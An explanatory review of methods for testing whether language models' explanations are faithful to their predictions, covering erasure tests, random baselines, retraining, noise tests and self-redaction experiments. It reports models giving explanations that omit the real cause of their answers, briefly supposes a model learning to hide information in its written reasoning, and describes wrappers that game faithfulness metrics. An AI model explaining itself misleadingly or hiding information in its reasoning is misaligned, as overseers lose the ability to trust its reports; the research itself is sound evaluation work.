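# Testing whether a model's explanations are tied to its predictions by perturbing inputs and explanations

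## What does it mean for an explanation to be tied to a prediction?

Many language models can classify a sentence or answer a question and explain their prediction in ordinary words. The explanation may convince a reader and still have nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction. To test for this, researchers perturb, or change, the input, the explanation or the model's numerical encoding of them, and record whether the prediction and explanation change together.

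In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) asked a model, "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The options were "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The model, a version of the language model T5 that they had trained on questions with human-written explanations, answered "have fun" and added that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". The answer is right and the reason is acceptable, though it says little. But the model could have produced the same output by picking the option that most often occurs near the word "friends" in its training data, then generating the sort of sentence that people write under such answers. Changing the question and observing both the answer and the explanation might show whether this happened, which reading the original output more closely cannot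 do.

The gap between what causes a prediction and what the explanation cites can be very wide. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) planted a known cause by opening multiple-choice questions with a sentence in which an unnamed expert endorses a wrong option. Across 2,116 questions and three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline near 22 percent. Eftekharizadeh then asked for the reason behind each answer. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8 percent of explanations cited the expert as the reason; in the fourth, 6.4 percent did.

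### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most later work takes its terms for this gap from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) illustrates the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to readers, while a list of the features people say they would rely on themselves would be perfectly plausible but contain no information about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake the attached explanation for the model's actual reasons.

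They also conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human ratings. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. If they could, they would not need the explanation. The test should not depend on the correct answers either, since a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too.

The form of an explanation limits how it can be tested. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In the premise, a white race dog is running on the track. In the hypothesis, it is running around his yard, so the label is contradiction. A highlight explanation consists of words selected from the input, so it could point to "track" and "yard" but could not state how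 they conflict. A free-text explanation is written in ordinary sentences and can state the conflict: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." An experimenter can test a highlight explanation by deleting the highlighted words from the input and checking whether the prediction changes. The same test does not work for a free-text explanation, because much of its content was never in the input.

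### How one model can learn two separate skills

A self-explaining model outputs both a prediction and a free-text explanation. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, built such models in two orders, predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. With *x* for the input, *y* for the prediction and *e* for the explanation, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the two orders as follows:

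- predict-then-explain: *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*), then *e* ~ p(*e* | *x*, *y*)
- explain-then-predict: *e* ~ p(*e* | *x*), then *y* ~ p(*y* | *x*, *e*)

At each step, the model has access to whatever is to the right of the bar. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, follows the second order. In either order, a model can ignore information it has access to, including its own explanation.

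The way these models learn does not close that gap. Camburu and colleagues trained their predict-then-explain model to minimise

L = α · L(label) + (1 − α) · L(explanation),

where the first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises departures from explanations that crowd workers had written, and α sets the balance between them. Neither term penalises an explanation for misdescribing how the model chose the label. The crowd workers explained why the label was correct and knew nothing of the model. Training can therefore drive both terms down by producing two skills, one for labelling inputs by whatever cues work and another for writing what a person would write about such an input under such a label.

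Results in the same paper suggest that this is more than a logical possibility. Camburu and colleagues trained a network on the hypothesis alone, and it labelled 66 of the first 100 test pairs correctly. It could exploit regularities in the data, such as the frequency of "sleeping" in contradictory hypotheses. A network that had to write explanations from the hypothesis alone got fewer than 7 in 100 right. Camburu and colleagues found this encouraging because the shortcuts that work for labelling do not work for explaining. But it also means that the two tasks reward different cues, so a model trained on both could use the shortcuts for its labels while drawing on both sentences for its explanations. Label accuracy was nearly the same with the explanation task (83.96 percent) as without it (84.01 percent). We would expect this if the model labelled pairs as before, though it is also consistent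 with a single process behind both labels and explanations.

Wiegreffe and colleagues raise the same possibility for larger models, which have enough parameters to learn both tasks well without sharing information between them. They studied a type of T5 model from *WT5?!* (2020), which concedes in its conclusion that the model might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

A designer could try to force the link between explanation and prediction by training one model to write explanations and another to predict from the explanation alone. For the hamburger question, the second model would have to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" from the explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", without seeing the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy. On the dataset that contains the hamburger question, a model that received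 only human-written explanations answered 84.84 percent of questions correctly, while one that also received the questions answered 90.42 percent correctly. When the explanations came from a model that had never seen the labels, accuracy without the questions dropped to 53.47 percent. Single models that produce both the prediction and the explanation do better and are simpler to build, but the tie between their two outputs has to be measured.

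### Association as a necessary condition

The tests measure association, the degree to which a model's explanation and prediction depend on each other or on the same things. Wiegreffe and colleagues claim that association is a necessary property of a faithful explanation. If an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its prediction, a change that disrupts that process should also affect the explanation. An explanation that stays intact when the prediction breaks down, or that depends on quite different input words than the prediction does, is unlikely to be accurate. High association doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because other things, such as a general sensitivity to garbled input, can also produce it.

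Lyu and colleagues, who reviewed more than 110 explanation methods, treat the tests of Wiegreffe and colleagues as sanity checks that can disprove faithfulness but not prove it. They add that confidence in an explanation's faithfulness may reasonably grow with each check it passes, which is fair as long as an unfaithful explanation would probably have failed the check.

A failed test discredits the explanation as a description of how the model reached its prediction, but it does not show that separate mechanisms produced the explanation and the prediction. Eftekharizadeh points out that when an explanation doesn't mention the planted expert, the process that generated it may never have used the expert's sentence, or may have used it without mentioning it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, likewise note that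 a model could use the same parameters throughout and still contradict itself.

Parcalabescu and Frank would drop the word "faithfulness" for these tests. The tests compare outputs without looking inside the model, so in their view they measure self-consistency. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, reply that if changing part of the input shifts the prediction, the experimenter has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that part and can check the explanation against this fact. The reply seems right for the one dependence under test, but the explanation may still misdescribe the rest of the process.

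Researchers can easily end up treating a necessary condition for faithfulness as its definition. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a word into the input, such as "secretly" in a sentence about an employee who stayed late. It defines an explanation as faithful if it mentions the word when the word changed the model's decision and omits it when it didn't. This definition gives researchers something to train on, but it also lets an explanation count as faithful because of a single correct mention.

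### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind existing tests and left their merit for others to debate. One, the *model assumption*, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Two rules follow from it. An explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same decisions, and an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to a different decision from the model's own. Lyu and colleagues object that different sorting algorithms return identical lists by different steps, so identical behaviour does not imply identical reasoning. The objection defeats the first rule but not the second, which requires only that identical reasoning give identical predictions. Tests of simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output, rely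 on the second rule. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts it as the general principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

The *prediction assumption* holds that a model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs if and only if it reasons about them similarly. A method that gives different explanations for two such matching decisions is therefore unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues offer a counterexample with two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length. A classifier may recognise one cat by its body and the other by its ears, so two different explanations would both be correct. Here too, the assumption is more plausible in the other direction. If a small change to the input reverses the prediction, something in the process has changed, and a faithful explanation should reflect it. Atanasova, Camburu and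 colleagues (2023) use this idea in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* when they insert words into an input and look for them in the explanation. But Siegel and colleagues observe that a small shift in a label's probability, such as from 49 to 51 percent, may be enough to reverse a prediction.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Highlight explanations and the tests that delete highlighted words both depend on this assumption, but language often violates it. In "not bad", each word's contribution depends on the other, so removing either word changes the role of the one that remains.

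A strict verdict of "faithful" is probably unattainable. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so there will always be inputs on which it doesn't match the model's reasoning. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a study of systems that translate a model's internal activations into text, adopts the same view. One counterexample would show that a method is unfaithful if faithfulness were all or nothing, but if it comes in degrees, the result of a test is how often failures occur and on what kinds of input.

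### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

Whether an explanation comes before or after the answer limits the kind of faithfulness it can have. Siegel and colleagues call an explanation explanatorily faithful if it reflects the model's decision-making process. It is causally faithful if the prediction also depends causally on the written reasoning. In the hamburger example, the model output "have fun" before its explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused the answer, though it could still correctly describe what did. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, state the general rule that only reasoning that comes before the answer can be causally faithful.

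When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the answer can depend causally on that reasoning, but it doesn't have to, because a capable model may be able to solve the problem without the text. Even if the answer does depend on the text, the text may not accurately describe the model's reasons. Siegel and colleagues consider a model that has come to use words differently from humans, or that has learned under training pressure to hide information in its text. Editing that text would change the answer, yet a person who read it would come away with the wrong reasons. Tests that alter the explanation and observe the prediction give evidence about causal dependence, while most tests that alter the input give evidence about explanatory faithfulness. A good result on one kind of test therefore can't replace a result on the other.

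The main tests appear below. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised the noise test and the test of shared input words. The second uses attribution, which gives each input word a score estimating how much it contributed to an output. Atanasova and colleagues devised the counterfactual and input reconstruction tests, and Siegel and colleagues devised the correlational version of the counterfactual test.

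| Test | What the experimenter perturbs | What the experimenter measures | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the cited words from the input | Fall in the predicted label's probability | A small fall |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the cited words | Fall in the predicted label's probability | A large fall |
| Noise (robustness equivalence) | Adds random noise to the numerical encoding of the input | Changes in the labels and in the quality of the explanations | One breaks down while the other stays stable |
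| Shared input words (feature importance agreement) | Masks the words with the highest attribution for one output | Damage to the other output | No more damage than from masking random words |
| Counterfactual test | Inserts a word or short phrase into the input | Whether the prediction changes and the explanation mentions the insertion | The prediction changes and the explanation omits the insertion |
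| Correlational counterfactual test | Inserts a word into the input | Correlation between the shift in label probabilities and mentions of the word | A correlation near zero or below |
| Input reconstruction | Builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation | The prediction on the new input | A different prediction |
| Edited reasoning | Cuts short the reasoning written before the answer, or adds a mistake to it | The final answer | The answer stays the same |
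| Simulatability | Changes the input to a related one | An observer's success in guessing the model's output, with and without the explanation | The explanation brings no improvement |

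## Does the prediction change when the words an explanation cites are removed?

An erasure test deletes the words that a highlight explanation cites and compares the model's predictions before and after. If a model classifies a film review as positive and the explanation cites "superb", the model should be less confident once "superb" is deleted. If its confidence hardly changes, the prediction probably depended on something else, unless another word in the review is enough to keep the model confident.

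### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave erasure tests their usual form. Their benchmark combines seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the correct answer. Comparing a model's highlights with those marks shows whether the highlights are plausible. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two formulas. Let *x* be the input, *r* the cited words, and m(·) the probability that the model assigns, on a given text, to the label it predicted for the full input. Then

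- comprehensiveness = m(*x*) − m(*x* without *r*)
- sufficiency = m(*x*) − m(*r*)

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.30 without the cited words and 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so removing the cited words greatly reduced the model's confidence. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so those words alone are nearly enough to support the prediction. Cited words can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a review calls a film "not good", deleting "not" may reverse the prediction, but "not" alone gives the model little to base a prediction on. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, when the model becomes more confident without the cited words.

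Many explanation methods give every word a score and do not select a set. DeYoung and colleagues turned such scores into highlights by taking the top-scoring words, as many as people had marked on average in that dataset. Because any single cut-off is arbitrary, they also averaged over several deletion sizes:

average comprehensiveness = (1 / (|B| + 1)) · Σₖ [m(*x*) − m(*x* without *r*ₖ)], for k = 0 to |B|

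Here |B| is 5, and *r*₁ to *r*₅ are the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. The k = 0 term deletes nothing and contributes zero. If the five deletions lower the probability by 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, the average is 2.00 / 6, or about 0.33. A method scores higher when it ranks the influential words near the top. The average cannot be compared with a score from a single deletion. Average sufficiency works the same way.

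On e-SNLI, the natural language inference dataset of Camburu and colleagues, comprehensiveness varied widely with the explanation method. LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions on many altered copies of the input, averaged 0.437. Attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes when the model combines them, averaged only 0.105. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, attention agreed with the human marks far better than a random ranking did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect), but its comprehensiveness was −0.002. The model performed poorly on that task, which limits the evidence, but the result shows how highlighted words can look right to people even when removing them leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

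### The random baseline

A raw score can mislead because a model may lose confidence whichever words are removed. The obvious control is to delete the same number of words at random. If random deletion lowers confidence by 0.25 in the film review, only the remaining 0.35 of the 0.60 drop is evidence for the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues averaged their baseline over ten random rankings. On e-SNLI, the baseline scored 0.081, only 0.024 below attention.

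Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, show how scores can mislead without this control. They trained classifiers on one kind of review and tested them on others. They expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar text, but many scores rose. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, the attribution method DeepLift scored 0.16 for comprehensiveness on Yelp, 0.21 on film review sentences and 0.23 on longer film reviews. Random rankings scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19 on the same texts. DeepLift's lead was 0.04 every time, so the whole increase came from the model's predictions changing more when any words were removed. For a classifier trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, a random ranking scored 0.27, higher than both attention (0.22) and DeepLift (0.25). Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend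 trusting a method on unfamiliar text only if it scores above random.

These scores also correct for the model's initial confidence. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed the original probability, so its maximum is lower when the model is less confident. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore divide the fall in probability by the fall that results from blanking the entire input. In the film example, if a blank input gives "positive" a probability of 0.20, blanking produces a fall of 0.70, and the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.60 / 0.70, or 0.86.

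### The out-of-distribution objection

Deleting words usually leaves text that nobody would write. Such text is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike what the model saw in training, and the model may handle it erratically. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised this problem for image classifiers. When performance falls after a deletion, the experimenter cannot tell whether the model lost information it relied on or the input was just strange. Subtracting the random baseline solves this only if random deletions leave equally strange text. They may not, since a sentence without "superb" and "acting" is damaged differently from one without "the" and "of".

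Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the objection needs restating. For a single trained model, they say, removing the words clearly caused the drop, because the experimenter changed nothing else. They ask instead where the model's response to the damaged text came from. They imagine a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, the experimenter replaces the word with a mask, a placeholder that never appeared in this training. The model's output for the mask cannot reflect anything it learned from the data. It depends largely on accidents such as the random initial values of the model's weights, and those accidents affect the explanation's score. People expect an explanation to show what the model learned to treat as evidence, and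 Hase and colleagues call explanations that convey something else *socially misaligned*.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*. Suppose two reviews are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad", and the model classifies them as positive and negative, with each explanation citing the last word. Deleting that word leaves the same text in both cases, and the model can give that text only one label. One of the predictions therefore stays the same, and its explanation fails the test. Ge and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the test. One could reply that if the rest of the review already reads as positive, "good" really was dispensable. The disagreement is about whether to compare a word with its absence or with its opposite. The formulas use its absence, but no argument is given for that choice.

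The result also depends on how the words are removed. Hase and colleagues deleted random words from the inputs of two standard models, BERT and RoBERTa, in five ways and measured the remaining accuracy. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced the words with a mask or blocked the model's attention to them. Setting a word's numerical encoding to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than masking it did. Filling the gaps with words that another language model considered likely regularly left accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of stranger input, though the filled-in words may also have changed the meaning of the sentence. Two studies that delete the same words in different ways can therefore report quite different scores.

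### Remedies and their costs

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* proposes remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The experimenter uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance, removes the top fraction, trains a new model on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The experimenter trains five models for each explanation method and fraction to even out chance differences. Because each new model has trained on images with gaps, gaps alone should not lower its accuracy, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information that the remaining pixels could not replace. In a check on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75 percent of the features were gone and the deletions reached the informative ones. Wiegreffe and colleagues later applied the idea to predictions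 and free-text explanations together.

Retraining takes a lot of compute and changes what the experimenter is measuring. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, object that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. It may learn to rely on features that the original ignored, in which case an accurate explanation of the original would score badly. ROAR also rates a method across a whole dataset, so it cannot judge a single explanation. Finally, removing pixels can leave a gap in the shape of the object, such as a bird, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new model can use the positions of the missing pixels as cues.

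In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered attribution maps, which give each pixel a score, using procedures that relied on neither the model nor the data. These procedures cannot add information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR score, so a better score is not enough to show that a map contains more information about the model. Song and colleagues traced the improvement to a bias towards blurry maps. They observed this bias on three image datasets and in ROAD, a variant of ROAR, but it is unclear how far it carries over to text.

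Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on incomplete inputs before testing it. They add a copy of each input to the training data, keeping between 5 and 50 percent of its words at random, and give it the original label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. With words missing, the models' accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than that of normally trained models, and the method of removing words hardly mattered any more. The erasure scores changed a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations fell from 52.0 to 36.3 points. Hase and colleagues infer that out-of-distribution inputs had affected the earlier scores. That is likely, but training on incomplete inputs may also have taught the models to predict from whatever words remain, so that they actually depended less on any particular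 word. The method also can't be used to test a finished model, because it changes how the model is trained.

Soft masking keeps the model unchanged and removes part of each word instead of deleting whole words. A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes blanking some of these numbers at random, in proportion to the word's importance score. In the comprehensiveness test, a word with a score of 0.8 loses about 80 percent of its numbers, and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 10 percent. In the sufficiency test, they lose about 20 and 90 percent instead. This method uses the full range of scores without a cut-off, and a word disappears entirely only if its score is extreme. *ReAGent* (2024) and *Noiser* (2025) use soft versions of these tests to rate attribution methods for generative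 language models.

A half-blanked vector isn't a normal input either, and soft scores can lead to different conclusions from hard ones. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, divided each score by its random baseline, so that 1 means no better than chance. In French, hard comprehensiveness was 1.51 for a monolingual model and 1.06 for a multilingual one, while soft comprehensiveness was 1.10 for both. Zhao and Aletras cite earlier evidence that soft scores are more robust. But scores this close to 1 make it hard to tell good explanations from bad, and the soft measure may show no gap simply because it is less sensitive. A method that gives every word a high score also keeps more of the input in the sufficiency test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained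 Information* (2026) addresses this by first rescaling the scores to a set target, so that methods are compared with similar amounts of the input intact.

The last remedy is to replace the cited words with something natural. Ge and colleagues search for new values of the cited features that reverse the prediction. If a model predicts that someone is a student and the explanation cites the age group 10–16, they might change it to 35–48 and keep everything else. They then calculate

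score = validity / proximity,

where validity is the share of inputs for which a replacement reverses the prediction, and proximity is the average distance between the original inputs and the altered ones. An explanation scores well if small changes to the cited features are enough. With a handful of age groups the experimenter can try them all. With words there are too many options, so Ge and colleagues adjust the word's vector directly, and nothing in their formula requires the result to correspond to a real word. The version that scales to text can therefore bring back the unnatural inputs that the method was meant to avoid.

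Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, stay closer to real language. They swap words for near-synonyms, introduce small misspellings or change names and places until the prediction reverses, and keep only cases in which the model is at least 70 percent confident of its new label. Then they compare the explanation method's word rankings for the original and altered texts. They argue that the model's reasoning must have changed along with its prediction, so a faithful method should produce different rankings. They present this only as a necessary condition, and it is a weak one, because a method that ranked words at random would easily meet it.

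### Raising the score without a better explanation

Sun describes explanation methods that themselves use erasure, deleting, masking or replacing one word at a time and taking the change in the output as that word's importance. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) consider a simple test that deletes only the top-ranked word and checks whether the prediction reverses. They prove that the method that ranks words by the effect of deleting each one gets the best possible result on this test, by definition. If the test measured the quality of explanations, there would be no reason to use any other method.

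They then extended the argument to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their program builds a ranking one word at a time, keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step, and returns the ranking with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They ran it on a sentiment classifier, averaging over every deletion size.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
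|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 |

Even a search that kept one ranking at a time beat LIME and took less than a tenth of the time.

Zhou and Shah found little sign that such rankings exploit quirks of the formulas, a risk suggested by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Deleting words in the order of the searched ranking reversed the prediction after 25.2 percent of the words on average, compared with 28.1 percent for LIME. When they planted known cues in the data, the search found single inserted words perfectly but did no better than its rivals on some other kinds of cue. They therefore recommend using the search as an explanation method. That seems defensible, but a high erasure score is then no evidence in its favour, because the search would return the highest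 score it could find whatever the model was doing.

Hase and colleagues' results are less reassuring. They let each method run the model about 1,000 times per explanation and included a crude baseline that tries random sets of words and keeps the best. This random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On one dataset, the fragments it found made normally trained models slightly more confident than the full text did (a sufficiency of −1.5 points). For models that had been trained on fragments, sufficiency was much worse, at 15.4 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that the scores are easier to optimise when the inputs are out-of-distribution, because it's easier to find words that push the model's confidence to an extreme.

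Hsia and colleagues manipulated the model but not the explanations. They trained a detector to tell whether a text was an ordinary input, a set of cited words on its own, or an input with the cited words removed, which is easy because the three look so different. Then they wrapped the detector around a classifier. The classifier handles ordinary inputs as before. The wrapper outputs full confidence in the predicted label when given only the cited words, and zero confidence in that label when those words are removed.

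On film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89, without changing the explanations or the classifier's F1 score on full reviews (92.4). Highlights chosen at random rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the wrapper. Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, which scores highlights with a separate model trained on masked text, and found that highlights could still get top scores by encoding the label. For example, a highlighter might select a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

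The wrapper's scores are correct in a narrow sense, because the wrapped model does lose confidence when the cited words are removed. But the model's behaviour on damaged text doesn't show why it makes a prediction on normal text. Nobody would build the wrapper by accident, but a developer who trained a model to achieve high erasure scores could cause the same failure unintentionally, since learning to recognise damaged inputs is one way to achieve them.

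### Redacting the words that a model cites itself

A chat model can also name the important words itself. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested whether such lists match the model's behaviour. The model classifies a paragraph and lists the words it could not do the task without. The experimenter replaces those words with "REDACTED" and gives the new paragraph to the same model in a fresh session, so that the earlier conversation cannot influence the answer. The model may answer "unknown" in both sessions. If it can still classify the redacted paragraph, the list was wrong. In a variant, the model does the redacting. The procedure needs no access to probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

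Among 2023 models, the results varied by task and model. Llama 2 70B's word lists passed on simple synthetic stories and on an entailment task, but not on film reviews. The much smaller Mistral 7B was far better than any other model at listing words for film reviews. When the models redacted the text themselves, Falcon 40B did best on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues conclude that users cannot generally trust self-explanations, but add that a failure under one prompt doesn't prove that the model can't answer faithfully.

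They also argue that the marker causes no out-of-distribution problem, because lists and redactions gave similar results and a model should be familiar with text it has redacted itself. This argument is not very strong, since both versions put the same marker into the text. A model might also answer "unknown" because many words are redacted, regardless of which ones. Redacting the same number of random words would show how often this happens.

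Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to train models to cite words that affect their predictions. They asked two sizes of Tulu-2, a chat model based on Llama 2, for the single most important word in each input. Before training, redacting that word changed the prediction in only 12 to 25 percent of cases across three classification tasks. For training, they redacted each word of an input in turn, picked the one whose redaction most lowered the predicted label's probability, and taught the model to name it. After training, the rate was 20 to 46 percent, with increases in five of the six combinations of model and task and a decrease in the sixth. Training on correct labels alone brought little or no improvement.

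These rates are low partly because the highest possible rate is low. On the sentiment task, redacting the words that Doi and colleagues picked as training targets changed the smaller model's prediction in 34 percent of cases. The task has two labels, so if redacting any single word would reverse the prediction, redacting the most influential one would. In about two thirds of cases, no one-word answer could have passed. The trained model's 30 percent is therefore close to the maximum, and many of its failures occur because the prediction depends on several words. When the model could list any number of words, the rate was higher (45 percent after training, against 22 percent before), partly because longer lists delete more text. Doi and colleagues therefore also compared lists of equal length, and the trained model still did better.

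The training target is a one-word comprehensiveness score, so successful training should raise rates on a redaction test. To look for signs of a deeper change, Doi and colleagues tested a model trained to list words for sentiment on two other tasks, where it improved by 7.2 and 4.4 points. It also chose words that suited each task, such as "hate" and "can't" for sentiment and "Iraq" and "Microsoft" for news topics. They suggest that the model may have acquired a general ability to explain itself. It may equally have become better at guessing which words matter for a given task, which a person who had never seen the model could also do quite well.

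## Do the prediction and the explanation break down under the same noise?

Erasure tests do not suit free-text explanations, so Wiegreffe and colleagues instead added random noise to the numbers that represent the input and increased the noise until the model failed. They reasoned that if the label and the explanation are strongly associated, both should withstand light noise and fail at about the same level of heavier noise. They called this property robustness equivalence.

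### The model, the data and the noise

Wiegreffe and colleagues used T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters, as their self-explaining model. Its encoder turns the input into vectors, and its decoder generates the output from those vectors piece by piece. They trained the model to generate the label first, then the separator "explanation:", then the explanation.

The experiments used e-SNLI, which has about 549,000 training pairs and three labels, and two versions of CoS-E, the commonsense question set that includes the hamburger question. Version 1.0 has 7,610 training questions with three options each. Version 1.11 has 9,741 with five options each, but its annotations contain errors. Without noise, the model's accuracy was 90.81 percent on e-SNLI, 64.84 percent on CoS-E v1.0 and 55.61 percent on v1.11.

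At test time, the experimenters drew random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and added them to each input embedding, the vector that represents a piece of the input as it enters the encoder. The variance of the distribution, σ², sets the strength of the noise. At each level they recorded the model's accuracy and the share of labels that had changed. There are four possible outcomes:

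| | Explanation stable | Explanation unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Label stable** | Fits association | Counts against association |
| **Label unstable** | Counts against association | Fits association |

If only one output is stable, they conclude, the mechanisms that generate the two cannot be strongly associated.

### Scoring the explanations

A changed label is easy to spot. An explanation can change its wording and remain just as good, so Wiegreffe and colleagues needed a measure of quality. They trained two more T5 models to predict labels, one from the input and an explanation, the other from the input alone, and calculated

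explanation quality = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

On CoS-E v1.0, the model that received only the input got 69.16 percent of questions right. Human-written explanations raised this baseline by 21.26 points. Even without added noise, the self-explaining model's explanations lowered the baseline by 6.21 points.

Accuracy here means agreement with the correct label. Measures of simulatability normally use the self-explaining model's own prediction, but Wiegreffe and colleagues used the correct label because heavy noise often leaves the output without a usable prediction. As a result, an explanation can lose points for matching a wrong prediction. If the model answers "indigestion" and explains that hamburgers are hard on the stomach, the explanation will push the scoring model towards the wrong option. They acknowledge that a low score may reflect either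 poor explanations or wrong predictions. As a check, one of them judged 60 examples from each of two datasets by hand and agreed with the automatic score 82.5 percent of the time.

### Both outputs fail at similar noise levels

On CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell most between noise variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. On v1.11, explanation quality was also lowest at 20, and most label changes came between 10 and 20. On e-SNLI, most label changes came between 15 and 30. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that labels and explanations were highly associated on all three datasets.

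On the hamburger question, for example, the model kept its original answer, "have fun", and its original explanation up to a variance of 5. At 10 the explanation became "eating a hamburger with friends is fun", and at 15 it was a longer version of the original. Up to this point, the label was always right and the explanation still supported it. At 20, the model produced scrambled pieces of the question in place of the label, followed by "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 25 the output was a sentence fragment and a row of quotation marks, at 30 it was "a indigestion" repeated over and over, and at 35 it contained hardly any words.

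Beyond its minimum, the quality score rises again, although the explanations keep getting worse. Wiegreffe and colleagues expect this because a bad explanation can mislead the scoring model more than a meaningless one. The "indigestion" at 30 still points to a wrong option, but the output at 35 points to none. A scoring model that ignored the explanation would perform much like the one that never received it, so the score would be close to 0, which is better than the −6.21 for the intact explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore count all explanations beyond the minimum as unstable, whatever their score. This is sensible, but it requires reading the outputs, since the score alone can't distinguish a fair explanation from gibberish.

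### Other reasons for a joint failure

With enough noise, almost any model of this design would fail on both outputs. The decoder generates the label and the explanation from the same encoded input, so noise that destroys the encoding removes the information both depend on, even if the label is based on one word and the explanation on ten others. Two separately trained models, one for labels and one for explanations, would also both fail.

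Moderate noise is more informative because it could disrupt one output and not the other. A label that depended on a single strong cue might have tolerated much more noise than the explanations did. The results are evidence against a gap that large, but they're compatible with two separate processes that happen to be about equally sensitive to noise.

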